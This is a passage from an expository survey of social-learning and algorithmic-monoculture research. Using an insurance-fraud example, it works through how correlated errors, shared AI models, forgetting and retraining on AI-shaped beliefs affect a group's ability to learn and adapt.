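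Now let twenty outlets have good signals, with an error variance of 0.25, and twenty have poor ones, with a variance of 4. The good outlets put a weight of 0.8 on their signals and the poor ones only 0.2:

| Group | Weight on the new value, 12 | Weight on the old value, 10 | Average report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty good outlets | 0.8 | 0.2 | 11.6 |
| Twenty poor outlets | 0.2 | 0.8 | 10.4 |

A reader who knows these weights can solve two equations in two unknowns to get 4/3 × 11.6 − 1/3 × 10.4 = 12. The poor outlets are useful because they rely so heavily on the old number, which lets the reader subtract it. The formula for two estimates also gives the poor outlets a weight of −1/3. Ignoring signal noise, the good outlets' average has an error variance of 0.04 and the poor outlets' average 0.64, with a covariance of 0.16, so the weight is −0.12/0.36.

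With the noise in the signals included, the reader's error variance is about 0.015, compared with about 0.044 if all forty outlets had good signals. Replacing half the good outlets with poor ones therefore helps the reader. Dasaratha and colleagues prove a similar result for a whole group, in which making one member's signal worse can leave every member better informed.

The subtraction works only because the outlets' own errors are independent and mostly cancel within each group. Differences in quality cannot replace that independence. If all twenty good outlets made one identical error and all twenty poor outlets made another, the subtraction would leave an error variance of about 0.30, compared with 0.20 from copying a single good outlet.

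The benefit also appears in large random networks where everyone has many neighbours of at least two signal qualities. These networks have an equilibrium in which each agent learns last period's state almost perfectly, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of agents n grows. If everyone's signals are equally good and everyone sees everyone, the error does not shrink to zero, however many agents there are. With ρ = 0.99 and signals with an error variance of 100, Dasaratha and colleagues' formula gives an error variance of about 6.5 for each agent's estimate of the current state, even in a very large group. Making half of the signals worse would reduce it to 1 or less.

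They also compare the effects of differences in signals and differences in network position, which matters for any proposal to rearrange links. No network of agents with equally good signals can match the 1/n rate for nearly everyone. They ran a numerical exercise using real data on social ties in Indian villages and invented signal qualities. Raising the signal variance of half the people by 50%, while keeping the total information constant, improved learning by 6.5 times the typical variation between villages, a much larger gain than from having the best village network. Small differences in signal quality had little effect.

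Anti-imitation is demanding because agents must know which neighbours have poor signals and how much those neighbours rely on old information. A reader who gives all forty outlets equal weight gets 11 again, even though the outlets differ. Dasaratha and colleagues prove that groups cannot learn near-perfectly if their members never give negative weight to others' estimates and always rely on them to some extent. It is less demanding for everyone in such a group to give their own signal slightly more weight than seems best to them individually. This makes their estimates less alike, and everyone eventually benefits.

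### Forgetting old evidence

Engineers who design sensor networks and groups of robots let agents share beliefs constantly but make each agent discount what it learned long ago. *Adaptive Social Learning* (Bordignon, Matta and Sayed, 2020) shows why discounting is needed by simulating ten agents that forecast the weather. The data first point to sun and then, from step 200, to rain. With the standard method, which has no such discounting, an agent's beliefs barely moved until about step 350. It then forecast clouds before settling on rain around step 550.

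The standard method adds up all the evidence ever seen. Suppose each observation moves the log odds between two hypotheses towards the true one by 0.1 on average. After 1,000 observations, the log odds are about 100. If the other hypothesis then becomes true, it takes about another 1,000 observations to bring the log odds back to zero.

Bordignon and colleagues replace the standard update with

new belief in h ∝ (old belief in h)^(1−δ) × (likelihood of the new data under h)^δ.

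Here h is a hypothesis, ∝ means "in proportion to", and δ (delta), between 0 and 1, controls forgetting. Each agent then combines its belief with its neighbours' by averaging the logarithms of the beliefs. For a single agent, the log odds become 1 − δ times their old value plus δ times the new evidence, so an observation made m steps ago has weight δ(1 − δ)^m. In the example, the log odds now settle around 0.1 however long the old state lasted. After a shift, they reach zero in about ln 2 / −ln(1 − δ) observations.

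That is about 7 observations for δ = 0.1 and 69 for δ = 0.01. But a lone agent that forgets faster also makes more errors, because it bases its belief on fewer observations. If each observation's shift in the log odds is normally distributed with a variance of 0.2, the agent is wrong about 16% of the time with δ = 0.1 and less than 0.1% of the time with δ = 0.01, even when nothing has changed.

Other agents can ease this trade-off if their data are independent. Ten agents who average their beliefs equally at every step, with δ = 0.1, still respond in about 7 observations but are wrong only about 0.1% of the time. If all ten receive identical data, they are wrong 16% of the time, the same as one agent. Bordignon and colleagues' basic result, that agents learn the truth if δ is small enough, does not require independent data across agents, but their more detailed formulas for the error rate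 assume independence.

Forgetting cannot help if the agents misread the new evidence. A realistic photograph used to be a good sign that damage was genuine, but it tells an insurer much less once forgeries are common. Carpentiero, Bordignon and colleagues (2025) address this in *Doubly Adaptive Social Learning* by having agents also keep retraining the statistical models with which they interpret their data. The probability that an agent is wrong t steps after a shift is at most

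δ(c₁r₁^t + c₂r₂^t) + c₃(1 − δ)^(2t) + c₄δ + c₅η₁ + c₆η₂.

The c terms are constants, η₁ and η₂ (eta) set how much each new training example changes the models, and r₁ and r₂ are numbers below 1 that depend on η₁ and η₂. The terms containing t shrink toward zero as the agents adapt, while the last three remain. Smaller values of δ, η₁ and η₂ reduce the remaining error but slow adaptation, so the same trade-off also applies to retraining.

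Agents who use either method can adapt while sharing everything, so forgetting is an alternative to separating them. But this works only if evidence keeps arriving whatever the agents do. Without spot checks, an insurer that used forgetting would only become less sure of its old policy, and one that retrained its model would lack correctly labelled examples of the new fraud.

The group must also be able to detect the change from its data. No single agent has to distinguish all the hypotheses, as long as the group's combined evidence, weighted by each agent's influence, favours the true one. Carpentiero and colleagues demonstrate this with ten simulated agents who could not have identified the right hypothesis alone. Forgetting removes the need for agents who stick to different actions, but a group may still need members who observe different things.

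### Another meaning of "weakly connected"

Engineers in this field use "weakly connected" for something unrelated to slow or occasional contact. In *Information Exchange and Learning Dynamics over Weakly-Connected Adaptive Networks*, Ying and Sayed (2014) apply it to a network in which at least one group sends information to others and never receives any back. A vendor that updates its customers' models every hour but never collects their findings would fit this definition, however frequent the updates. Two insurers whose fraud managers compare notes once a year would not, because information flows both ways. (Graph theorists use the term more broadly, for any directed network that holds together once the directions of its links are ignored.)

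When influence runs only one way, from senders to receivers, it can prevent the receivers from learning from their own evidence. Ying and Sayed prove that the senders end up fully determining what the receivers learn, regardless of the receivers' own data. If a receiver gives a sender 20% of the weight at each round of averaging, its original view keeps only 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, of its weight after twenty rounds. The receiver keeps getting new data, but with small learning steps the repeated averaging outweighs it. This can be useful when a receiver's data contain outliers. But if the receivers are the first to see a shift, that information never reaches the senders, and the receivers themselves learn to disregard it.

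The models in this table all rely on some form of independence, but only Acemoglu and colleagues' model relies on separate communities to adapt.

| Model | Source of new information | What restores adaptivity | What must be independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Mistakes, and contact with agents who act differently | Small communities with slow links to a large core | The timing of mistakes and contacts |
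| Moscarini and colleagues | One free private signal per person | Old choices lose value until private signals count again | Errors in people's signals |
| Lévy and colleagues | Private signals, which may cost something | Some agents keep using signals even when others agree | Errors in agents' signals |
| Dasaratha and colleagues | A private signal for each agent in every period | Neighbours with signals of different quality, and agents who can subtract old information | Errors in agents' signals |
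| Bordignon and colleagues; Carpentiero and colleagues | A stream of data to the agents | Discounting old evidence and, in the 2025 version, retraining | Each agent's data over time; also data across agents, if sharing is to reduce errors fully |

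## What shared data and weights do to the theory

Acemoglu and colleagues prove their results for agents that start out identical and diverge because they make mistakes and hear news at different times. Copies of one AI model also start out identical, but they have fewer ways to diverge. The results carry over only if the leaves of a star network keep playing different actions, agents make their mistakes separately, and agents interpret new evidence correctly when they meet it. Shared data and weights threaten all three conditions. The theory also assumes that nobody can detect a shift from their own payoffs, which is too pessimistic for much software because a deployment can count its own errors.

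### Leaves that all hold the same action

A star network adapts because slow contact keeps some of its leaves on an old action. If every deployment runs one vendor's model, the vendor can correct them all overnight with a single update. The update works like a strong link to every deployment, even if the deployments never contact each other. No leaf then keeps the old action, so the weak links have no alternative to pass on, and after the next shift the core and all the leaves are wrong.

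Some differences between deployments can persist. A customer that refuses updates is the software equivalent of an out-of-date leaf. Deployments with the same weights can also have different memories and instructions. *Monoculture or Multiplicity: Which Is It?* compares 50 language models and finds that they are similar, but that varying the prompts produces some diversity.

However, a leaf has to keep taking a different action, not just use different wording, for long enough to observe the payoff. If two insurers' models write different letters to customers but send assessors to the same cars, neither insurer learns anything from the other. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which tests language models in games that reward either matching or different actions, gives some reason for concern. It concludes that the forces that make these agents good at coordinating also make a system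 of them fragile where varied actions are valuable.

### Mistakes at the same moment

In the weak-links model, one randomly chosen agent makes a mistake at a time. But copies of the same software make the same mistakes if they get the same inputs and nothing in them is random. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so copies don't all make a mistake at exactly the same moment. Even so, a mistake that comes from the weights will tend to recur in every copy that gets the same kind of input.

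A strongly linked group of 1,000 can score about 0.955 because its members' separate mistakes add up to ten per unit of time. If all 1,000 make the same mistake at the same moment, the group tries the other action only once in 100 units of time, and its score falls to 0.505.

Weak links do not solve this problem, because they help only when the linked agents are doing different things. When all the copies make the same mistake, they receive the same payoff and choose the same next action, so they behave like one strongly linked group even if no links connect them.

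### Evidence that every copy misreads

In the theoretical model, contact between two agents reveals for certain which action is better, but real evidence needs interpreting. If a small insurer discovers the inflated repair bills and sends the file to a large one, the large insurer's AI model still has to recognise the fraud.

Suppose the model has a 50% chance of misreading each report of the fraud. If its errors are independent, five reports leave only a 3% chance of missing the fraud. If the errors come from a gap in the training data, the model will misread the fifth report for the same reason as the first, and the chance of missing the fraud stays at 50%. The small insurer's model may have the same gap, in which case it won't recognise the fraud when it comes across it.

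Insurers can partly avoid this by exchanging evidence that no model has to interpret. For example, if an assessor finds that a supposedly crushed bumper is intact, that finding is useful to the large insurer no matter how its model scores the photographs.

### Counting one's own errors

Suppose an insurer's model normally gets 2% of randomly checked claims wrong, and a new fraud raises this to 4%. The insurer needs about 440 checked claims before the rise amounts to three standard deviations, a common threshold for ruling out chance. At five checks a week, this takes about 88 weeks. If forty insurers run the same model on similar claims, they are all estimating the same error rate, so they can pool their checks. At 200 checks a week, they need just over two weeks. With forty different models, they would have forty error rates to estimate, and a rise in one would be weaker evidence of a rise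 in the others.

Sharing a model therefore helps with monitoring. But an insurer that checks only the claims the model flags never counts the forged claims it paid. If it used the same model to review those payments, the model would miss the same forgeries again.

A higher error rate also doesn't show which action to take instead, unless there are only two to choose from. An insurer with dozens of possible checks on repair bills, for example, still needs somebody to find one that works.

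### How little extra copies add

Correlation also limits how much a group gains from its size. If n learners each make an estimate with variance v, and every pair of estimates has correlation r, the variance of their average is

v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The average of m independent estimates would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of learners:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

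If r is 0.3, a value chosen for illustration, ten learners count as about 2.7 independent learners and 100 count as about 3.3. The total can never exceed 1/r, or about 3.33, however many learners are added. But Jo and colleagues show that the measured correlation depends on the analyst's choices, so a set of models has no single value of r.

This formula describes averaging, but in a star only one leaf has to find the new action. In another invented example, there is a 40% chance after a shift that all the leaves share a blind spot and none can find the new action. Otherwise, each leaf independently finds it with probability 0.1, so a single leaf succeeds 6% of the time overall.

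| Number of leaves | At least one succeeds, with the shared blind spot | At least one succeeds, if leaves with the same 6% success rate are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 46% |
| 20 | 53% | 71% |
| 50 | 60% | 95% |
| 200 | 60% | over 99.9% |

Adding leaves cannot raise the middle column above 60%. This also limits the star network's score, which would otherwise approach 1 as the network grows. On average, half of all shocks leave the core on the worse action, and in 40% of those cases no leaf can correct it, so the score cannot exceed ½ + ½ × 0.6 = 0.8.

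The correlation between any two leaves' successes in this example is only about 0.04, so an analyst who measured it could easily conclude, wrongly, that the leaves were almost independent. The effective number of leaves, about 23.5 for a very large group, is also misleading. With that many independent leaves, at least one would succeed about 77% of the time, well above the true ceiling of 60%. To learn how often a whole group will miss something, one has to measure how often all its members fail together.

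Adding a second, unrelated model helps much more than adding copies of the first. Splitting the 50 leaves evenly between two models with independent blind spots raises the chance that at least one leaf succeeds from 60% to about 80%. Splitting them evenly among five such models raises it to about 92%.

### Several models from one dataset

A vendor could try to create this kind of independence by training several models on the data it already has. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Lee Cohen, Jon Kleinberg and Omer Reingold examine how far this can work. They consider k models that are each accurate overall and measure the probability that all k get the same input wrong.

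Let q be the probability that one training run produces a model that gets a particular claim wrong. If the vendor trains k models, each on its own independent dataset, the probability that they all get the claim wrong is q^k. With q = 0.1 and five models, that is one in 100,000. If the vendor trains all five on the same dataset, that probability depends on what causes the errors.

Some failures come from random choices made in training, such as the order of the examples, which are set by a number called the seed. If 10% of seeds lead to an error on this claim whatever the dataset, five models trained on the same data with fresh seeds will all fail only once in 100,000 times. Other failures come from the dataset itself. If 10% of possible datasets are misleading about this claim and every seed fails on them, all the models trained on one dataset will fail together 10% of the time, whether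 there are five or 500. A single model fails 10% of the time in both cases, so the vendor can't tell from its error rate which case applies.

Cohen and colleagues prove that fresh seeds help when a training method is replicable, in the sense that with a fixed seed it nearly always makes the same prediction on a given input, whichever sample it trains on. If ρ (rho) is the largest probability that two samples lead to different predictions, and q is below ½, then the chance that all k models fail is at most

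(2q + √ρ)^k.

This bound holds for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of samples. With q = 0.05, ρ = 0.01 and five models, the bound is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000, for at least 90% of samples. Replicable training is designed to give consistent results, but it also produces useful variety, because if the sample hardly affects the prediction, most of the remaining errors must come from the seed, which the vendor can change. But replicable training needs far more data, and Cohen and colleagues note that giving each model its own data usually takes less.

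### When nobody has seen the case

Training models with different random seeds does not add evidence missing from their shared data. If one claim in 1,000 belongs to a rare type, a random sample of 1,000 claims contains none of that type about 37% of the time. All models trained on such a sample lack the same information. Reducing the risk of missing the rare type entirely to 1% takes about 4,600 claims, and reducing it to 0.1% takes about 6,900. Each tenfold reduction requires roughly 2,300 more claims, however many models the vendor trains.

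Cohen and colleagues turn this into a general lower bound. For some learning problems, keeping the probability of joint failure on a given input below γ requires at least on the order of log(1/γ) times as much data as ordinary accuracy. This is a worst-case result, so many problems may be easier.

The proof limits how much the models can gain by guessing differently about cases they have never seen. It places one positive case at random among a very large number of negative ones. If the sample misses the positive case, it contains only negatives and gives no information about where the positive is. Each model could label some unseen cases positive, but doing so often would reduce its accuracy. Forty models that may each be wrong on 1% of cases can together label at most about 40% of the unseen cases positive, so more than half the time all forty miss the hidden one.

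These results assume that the world stays the same while the vendor collects data. The problem is worse after a shift. A type of fraud that did not exist last year never appears in last year's claims, so collecting more of those claims won't help, and the vendor needs data from after the shift.

A shared base model adds another way for deployments to fail together. Suppose 90% of possible base models lead to a 5% error rate on some type of claim after fine-tuning, and the other 10% lead to a 95% error rate, for an average of 14%. Five deployments on five independently trained base models would all fail about once in 19,000 times. If all five fine-tune the same base model, they all fail about 7.7% of the time, almost entirely because that model is sometimes one with the 95% error rate. Cohen and colleagues prove the general inequality behind this example and point out that rerunning only the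 fine-tuning usually cannot repair a blind spot in the base model.

### Which differences between deployments help

Deployments can therefore differ in many ways that don't help them after a shift. Fresh seeds and random sampling of outputs are easy to add, and they can help when the model can already produce the right answer. Different instructions can help in a similar way, and they can also make a deployment try an action that random sampling might never produce.

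Fine-tuning helps only if it introduces different information. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) studies hiring decisions across ten model families and finds that post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, made the models agree more. It suggests varying the data and methods of post-training. An insurer that fine-tunes on the vendor's standard fraud cases would probably make its model more like the other customers' models. If it fine-tunes on last month's spot checks instead, it might learn something that nobody else knows.

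Training models on separate data leaves each with fewer examples, but *Monoculture Robust Learning* uses an earlier result to show that splitting the data can still be worthwhile. If 2n correctly labelled examples are split in half and one model is trained to fit each half perfectly, the share of inputs that both models get wrong shrinks in proportion to d/n, where d measures the complexity of the set of possible models. If a single model is trained on all the data and used twice, its worst-case error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to (d/n) × log(n/d). The result assumes that some model in the set is exactly right. If none is, both halves may lead to the same error.

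Disagreement between models is useful only when it keeps them from sharing the same errors. Two models can agree on nearly every claim and still provide this benefit if they differ on the few that one of them gets wrong. A third model that contradicted both at random would add variety but also more mistakes. For adaptation, the most useful differences are therefore in what deployments observe and try after a shift, and in whether their underlying models can interpret the resulting evidence.

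### Identical agents that need to act differently

Identical agents can get stuck even when everyone would gain if they acted differently from one another. *The Symmetry Trap* (Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference) studies games in which each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. It proves that players who start with the same parameters and learn by following the gradient, the direction that most improves their payoff, end up at an equilibrium that is often worse for everyone than another outcome.

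A simple game shows the mechanism. Two insurers each inspect garages in either the north or the south, and each earns 1 if they cover different regions and 0 if they don't. Let x and y be their probabilities of choosing the north. The first insurer's expected payoff is

x(1 − y) + (1 − x)y,

which changes by 1 − 2y for each unit increase in x. If both start at 0.7, this slope is −0.4 for both, so they lower their probabilities by the same amount until both reach 0.5. They then cover different regions only half the time and earn ½ each, although a fixed division of the work would earn each of them 1.

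If they start at 0.51 and 0.49 instead, the slopes are +0.02 and −0.02. One probability rises and the other falls until one insurer always inspects the north and the other always inspects the south. In this game, players settle on the even mixture only if they are exactly alike, so even a tiny difference is enough to separate them. But Karuturi and colleagues derive a threshold, δ* (delta star), below which differences in architecture fail to break the symmetry, so a small difference between models may have no effect.

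The proof requires agents that stay exactly alike. Copies that learn from different customers get different gradients, which could make them diverge even if they share a design. Deployed language models usually don't update their weights between interactions, so the paper's test with language models is more relevant to current deployments than the proof. The models played repeated rounds of Hawk–Dove, a game in which two players contest a prize. An aggressive player beats a yielding one, but two aggressive players hurt each other. Karuturi and colleagues report significant welfare losses under monoculture in this test, as well as in tests with simulated learning agents and with firms choosing how much to produce. The p-values were below 10⁻⁸ in every comparison, which practically rules out chance but doesn't show how large the losses were.

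Exploration has a similar structure, because a group may need only one member to test a new action, and each would rather another member did it. Suppose a successful test is worth 1 to every insurer and costs ½ to the one that runs it. If identical insurers all choose at random with the same probability of testing, and none can gain by changing that probability, the chance that nobody tests is (½)^(n/(n−1)). This is 25% with two insurers and about 49% with forty. Adding identical insurers makes a test less likely because each relies more on the others.

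A rota would solve this without changing anyone's model. Each week, only one insurer's instructions would include the test. Baek, Bastani and Chen find that deliberate differences of this kind can be valuable in hiring. In their model, firms use a common algorithm to choose from a shared pool of applicants. If they all pursue the highest scorers, they compete for the same people. If they take their rivals into account, they spread out, which benefits both firms and applicants. The gain grows in proportion to the number of firms. Shared weights make identical behaviour likely, but different instructions or incentives can still lead firms to act differently.

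### A more accurate algorithm and worse decisions

So far, sharing has caused problems mainly when the world changes or the agents need to divide up work. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can lower the quality of decisions even when the world is stable and the algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces.

In their model, two firms hire one candidate each. They choose in random order, and each takes the best remaining candidate on its list. A firm can use its own private ranking or buy a more accurate one from a vendor, which sells the same ranking to both. The theorem has two conditions:

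- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice of either is better on average than its own second choice.
- A firm that hires second does better on average if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking, because a good candidate is more likely to be left.

Under these conditions, however accurate the private rankings are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose to use, even though both would be better off if neither used it.

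This small example uses the Mallows model of rankings, which always meets the two conditions. Three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's likelihood by 2 for a private ranking and by 2.2 for the algorithm. Private rankings therefore put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of the candidate a firm hires.

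| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 1.241 | 1.227 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.282 | 1.239 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and get 1.239, slightly less than the 1.241 they would get if both kept their own rankings. The firm that hires second always gets the algorithm's second choice when the ranking is shared, but often gets its own first choice when the rankings are separate, which gives the two firms a second independent opinion about who is best.

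The loss in this example is small, about 0.2%, and occurs only when the algorithm's factor is between about 2.14 and 2.22. Below that range, a firm would prefer its own ranking when its rival used the algorithm, and above it, the extra accuracy would outweigh the lost independence. Kleinberg and Raghavan give an example with a loss of about 4%, and another with three firms, in which each firm's average falls from about 0.552 to 0.551. Their conditions also fail in some standard models. In one, sharing a ranking makes no difference. In another, with 15 candidates, a firm does better to share its rival's ranking than to use an equally accurate independent one.

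The theorem depends on competition for the same candidates, but an insurer that pays a forged claim doesn't take a good option away from the next insurer.

### The defence of monoculture

Hedden and Raghavan argue that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. One common objection is that an applicant rejected by a shared algorithm has nowhere else to go. They reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be left without work whether firms use one algorithm or many. Firms that share a ranking also can't all hire the top candidate, so most of them have to try someone further down the list.

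This reply depends on the number of places being fixed. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that it would not apply to film awards, because every jury can give its prize to the same actor. Fraud screening is closer to film awards than to hiring, because all forty insurers can pay the same kind of forged claim, and none of them has to investigate a claim that the shared model ranks low.

Competition may also limit the damage. If everyone relies on one algorithm, a firm that finds information the algorithm lacks can profit from it. Hedden and Raghavan report that when firms choose freely among shared and independent rankings, the best possible total quality is at most twice what the firms achieve. A factor of two would still be a large loss, although they expect the loss to be much smaller outside unusual cases. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also derives a tight bound for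 a hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. But firms have less incentive to look for new information if competitors can copy a discovery immediately.

Their strongest argument concerns ensembles, which combine several models into one. They simulated hiring from 1,000 candidates under three arrangements: one ordinary shared algorithm, a separate algorithm for each firm, and a shared ensemble that averaged the separate algorithms' scores. The ensemble led to the best hires, the separate algorithms to slightly worse ones, and the ordinary shared algorithm to the worst. They also simulated firms choosing among 100 candidates over 200 rounds and learning from everyone's results. The ensemble lost far less value than the other arrangements, and by the end it had revealed about as much about who the best candidates were as the separate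 algorithms had.

The separate algorithms in these simulations started with independent information. The number of algorithms in use may matter less than the amount of independent information behind them. If 100 models' errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging them reduces the noise only as much as averaging 3.3 independent models would. Hedden and Raghavan also question whether ensembles are practical, since somebody has to collect the data and build all the separate models.

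These simulations also keep the candidates' underlying quality fixed. After a shift, averaging can hide a change in one model's score. If one of forty models raises its fraud score for a claim from 0.1 to 0.9 and the other scores stay the same, the average rises by only 0.02. An ensemble that used the highest score would flag the claim, but it would also pass on every false alarm from all forty models. An insurer could explore at a cost it controls by sending investigators a random sample of the claims that only one model flags.

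## Models of AI systems that retrain on beliefs they have shaped

A shared model can also change the evidence that its next version learns from. For example, people may repeat a chatbot's answers in text that later versions train on. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this retraining loop mathematically. Two of its four authors, Daron Acemoglu and Asuman Ozdaglar, also worked on the weak-links model. The new model concerns how accurately a group estimates a number that never changes, not how quickly the group responds to a shift.

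### An AI that averages beliefs

Each person starts with one private estimate of the number, equal to the truth plus an independent error, and receives no further evidence. In each round, everyone replaces their estimate with a weighted average of the current estimates of the people they listen to. Economists call this the DeGroot model. If everyone can influence everyone else, at least indirectly, the estimates converge on a single number, the consensus.

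Acemoglu and colleagues add an AI that averages people's beliefs and reports the result back to them. If a(t) is the AI's answer in round t and m(t) is its weighted average of people's current estimates, its next answer is

a(t+1) = ρa(t) + (1 − ρ)m(t).

Each person then combines what they hear from other people with the AI's answer:

new estimate = (1 − β) × (average of the people they listen to) + β × a(t).

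The results depend on three quantities:

- The training weights, α (alpha), set how much each person's or group's beliefs count in the average m(t).
- Inertia, ρ (rho), is the share of its old answer that the AI keeps. A low ρ means fast updating: at ρ = 0.1, 90% of the next answer comes from current beliefs, and at ρ = 0.99 only 1% does.
- Reliance, β (beta), is the weight a person gives to the AI, and it can differ between people.

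Everyone's original estimate is equally accurate, so the best available answer is the simple average of these estimates. The learning gap is the distance between that average and the consensus. An AI improves learning if the gap is smaller with it than without it. The AI in this model makes no errors of its own, so any harm comes from retraining on beliefs it has shaped.

### Two regions and one AI

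Suppose thirty insurers, twenty in the north and ten in the south, are estimating the national share of motor claims that are fraudulent. Two insurers in the same region are five times as likely to be in contact as two in different regions. A northern insurer then gives 10/11 of its weight to northern estimates and 1/11 to southern ones, while a southern insurer gives 2/7 to northern estimates and 5/7 to southern ones. By chance, the original estimates average 10% in the north and 4% in the south, so the best answer is 8%, the average across all thirty insurers.

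Without an AI, the insurers converge on 8.55%. Southern insurers give much more weight to northern estimates than northern insurers give to southern ones, so northern estimates have 76% of the influence although only 67% of the insurers are in the north.

The example now includes an AI whose training weights are two-thirds for the north and one-third for the south, in proportion to their numbers. Northern insurers give the AI a weight of 5%, while southern insurers give it 90%. With fast updating (ρ = 0.1), the estimates change as follows.

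| Round | North | South | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00% | 4.00% | none yet |
| 1 | 9.45% | 5.71% | 8.00% |
| 2 | 9.06% | 7.88% | 8.19% |
| 3 | 8.91% | 8.19% | 8.62% |
| Long run | 8.78% | 8.78% | 8.78% |

The AI's answer in round 1 is exactly right because it comes from estimates that nobody has influenced yet. In round 2, the southern insurers replace most of their own evidence with that answer. The AI still takes a third of its training data from the south, but those data now mostly repeat its previous answer. Only the north still contributes much of its own evidence, so it pulls the consensus to 8.78%, further from 8% than it would have been without the AI.

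With ρ = 0.99, the same insurers converge on 8.05%. The AI updates so slowly that both regions adopt its answer before their beliefs can distort it. Acemoglu and colleagues' formula implies that as ρ approaches 1, the group's consensus always approaches the AI's first answer. Slow updating therefore works well here only because that first answer was good.

### Why fast updating is fragile

The AI's operator could correct the fast-updating case by giving the north less training weight, but the right correction depends on who uses the AI. This table shows which northern training weights would bring the consensus closer to 8% than it would be without an AI.

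| Reliance on the AI | Fast updating, ρ = 0.1 | Slow updating, ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| North 5%, south 90% | 24% to 55% | 56% to 75% |
| North 90%, south 5% | 60% to 84% | 58% to 76% |

No training weight improves learning in both cases when updating is fast, but when updating is slow, any weight from 58% to 75% does, including the obvious choice of 67%.

Acemoglu and colleagues' main theorem generalises this. They require the AI to improve learning at every possible level of reliance in each region, and across a range of segregation. They measure segregation by h, the ratio of the chance of contact within a region to the chance of contact between regions. The range of h must start above 2π and extend beyond 20π, where π is the number of members in the larger region divided by the number in the smaller one. Under these conditions, at most an isolated training weight meets the requirement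 when ρ is below a critical value, while a whole range of weights does when ρ is above it.

The critical value is always at least ½ and can be much higher. For regions with a size ratio of 2 and values of h from 5 to 50, the paper's formulas give a value of about 0.984. To reach that value, an AI could replace at most about 1.6% of its answer in each round.

This standard is very demanding because it covers extreme cases in which one region relies on the AI almost completely and the other ignores it, and those cases determine the critical value. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that if the operator knows the network and who relies on the AI, some range of training weights improves learning at any updating speed. An operator with good data about its users could therefore update quickly without making learning worse. The theorem shows only that fast retraining is fragile when the operator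 lacks such data, not that it is harmful.

Giving a minority extra weight is not a safe substitute for those data. Suppose both regions give the AI a weight of 10%, ρ is 0.5, and the smaller southern region gets 60% of the training weight.

| Contact within a region, compared with between regions | Consensus without the AI | Consensus with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 8.00% | 7.73% |
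| Five times as likely | 8.55% | 7.94% |
| Fifty times as likely | 8.77% | 7.07% |

The extra weight helps only at moderate segregation. In a well-mixed network there is no northern bias to correct, and in a highly segregated one the correction overshoots. If both regions rely on the AI equally and the north, which is the majority, gets more than 80% of the training weight, the AI increases the learning gap at every level of segregation.

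### Separate aggregators for separate topics

Acemoglu and colleagues then compare one AI for everyone with local aggregators, which could be specialised AI models or older institutions such as local newspapers. There are now two topics, and each region has evidence about only one. For example, northern insurers might know about hail damage and southern insurers about flood damage. Each local aggregator covers one topic and trains only on the region that has evidence about it.

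People with no evidence about a topic start with an estimate of zero, and their neighbours average that zero in as if it were evidence. If the true value for each topic is 1, the thirty insurers' estimates without an aggregator end up 24% too low on the north's topic and 76% too low on the south's. If each region instead gives a weight of 50% to the aggregator for its own topic and 20% to the other aggregator, with ρ = 0.5, the shortfalls drop to 8% and 28%.

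The paper proves that local aggregators reduce the error on both topics, however fast they update, and that replacing them with a single global AI makes learning worse on at least one topic. The global AI uses the same training weights for both topics, and the regions rely on it equally for both, so the north has the same share of influence, w, on each. The shortfall is 1 − w on the north's topic and w on the south's, so the two always add up to 100%. They also add up to 100% without any aggregator. Local aggregators reduce both shortfalls, so the total is less than 100%, and a global AI cannot match them on both topics.

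The proof assumes that each region has evidence only about its own topic and relies on its own aggregator more than the other region does. The evidence assumption matters more. The paper's formulas give an improvement on both topics even if the reliance assumption fails, because a region without evidence benefits from relying on an aggregator that trains on people who have some.

Somebody must also know in advance which region to train each aggregator on. That is reasonable for hail and floods, but nobody knows which insurer will see a new kind of fraud first. The weak-links model does not require this knowledge, because the core of a star network can learn from whichever leaf is right.

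"Global" here also has a narrow meaning, which is that the same training weights apply to every topic. A single large AI model that gave northern insurers more weight on hail and southern insurers more weight on floods would count as two local aggregators. The theorem is therefore an argument against uniform weights, and a company could avoid the problem within one model by varying the weights by topic. The local aggregators have no errors of their own, so the result cannot show whether several AIs built on the same base model would do as well.

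### Whether errors grow or die out

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, let the AI itself be wrong and ask whether its errors fade or grow as people repeat them and the AI retrains on the result. They measure the distortion of a person's beliefs by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If E is the average distortion in society and q is the AI's distortion, then after the initial differences between people have faded,

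next E = (1 − δ)[g(1 − μ)E + μ(1 − κ)q]

next q = γq + (1 − γ)E.

Here δ (delta) is the share of distortion that people remove by checking or forgetting, and g is the factor by which distortion grows when people repeat it to each other. (Bos and Bosi write g as α, which is unrelated to training weights.) The share of people's information that comes from AI is μ (mu), and κ (kappa) is the share of the AI's distortion that a regulator filters out. The AI keeps a share γ (gamma) of its old distortion each time it retrains. The equations are approximate and apply to beliefs near the truth, so they can show whether small errors start to grow but not how large they eventually become.

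Distortion dies out if

(1 − δ)[g(1 − μ) + μ(1 − κ)] < 1.

To see why, suppose society and the AI both start with a distortion of 1. The left-hand side is then society's distortion in the next round. If it is below 1, society has improved, and the AI will improve too because it retrains on society's average. The retraining speed affects how long errors take to fade or grow, but not which happens, because it does not appear in the condition.

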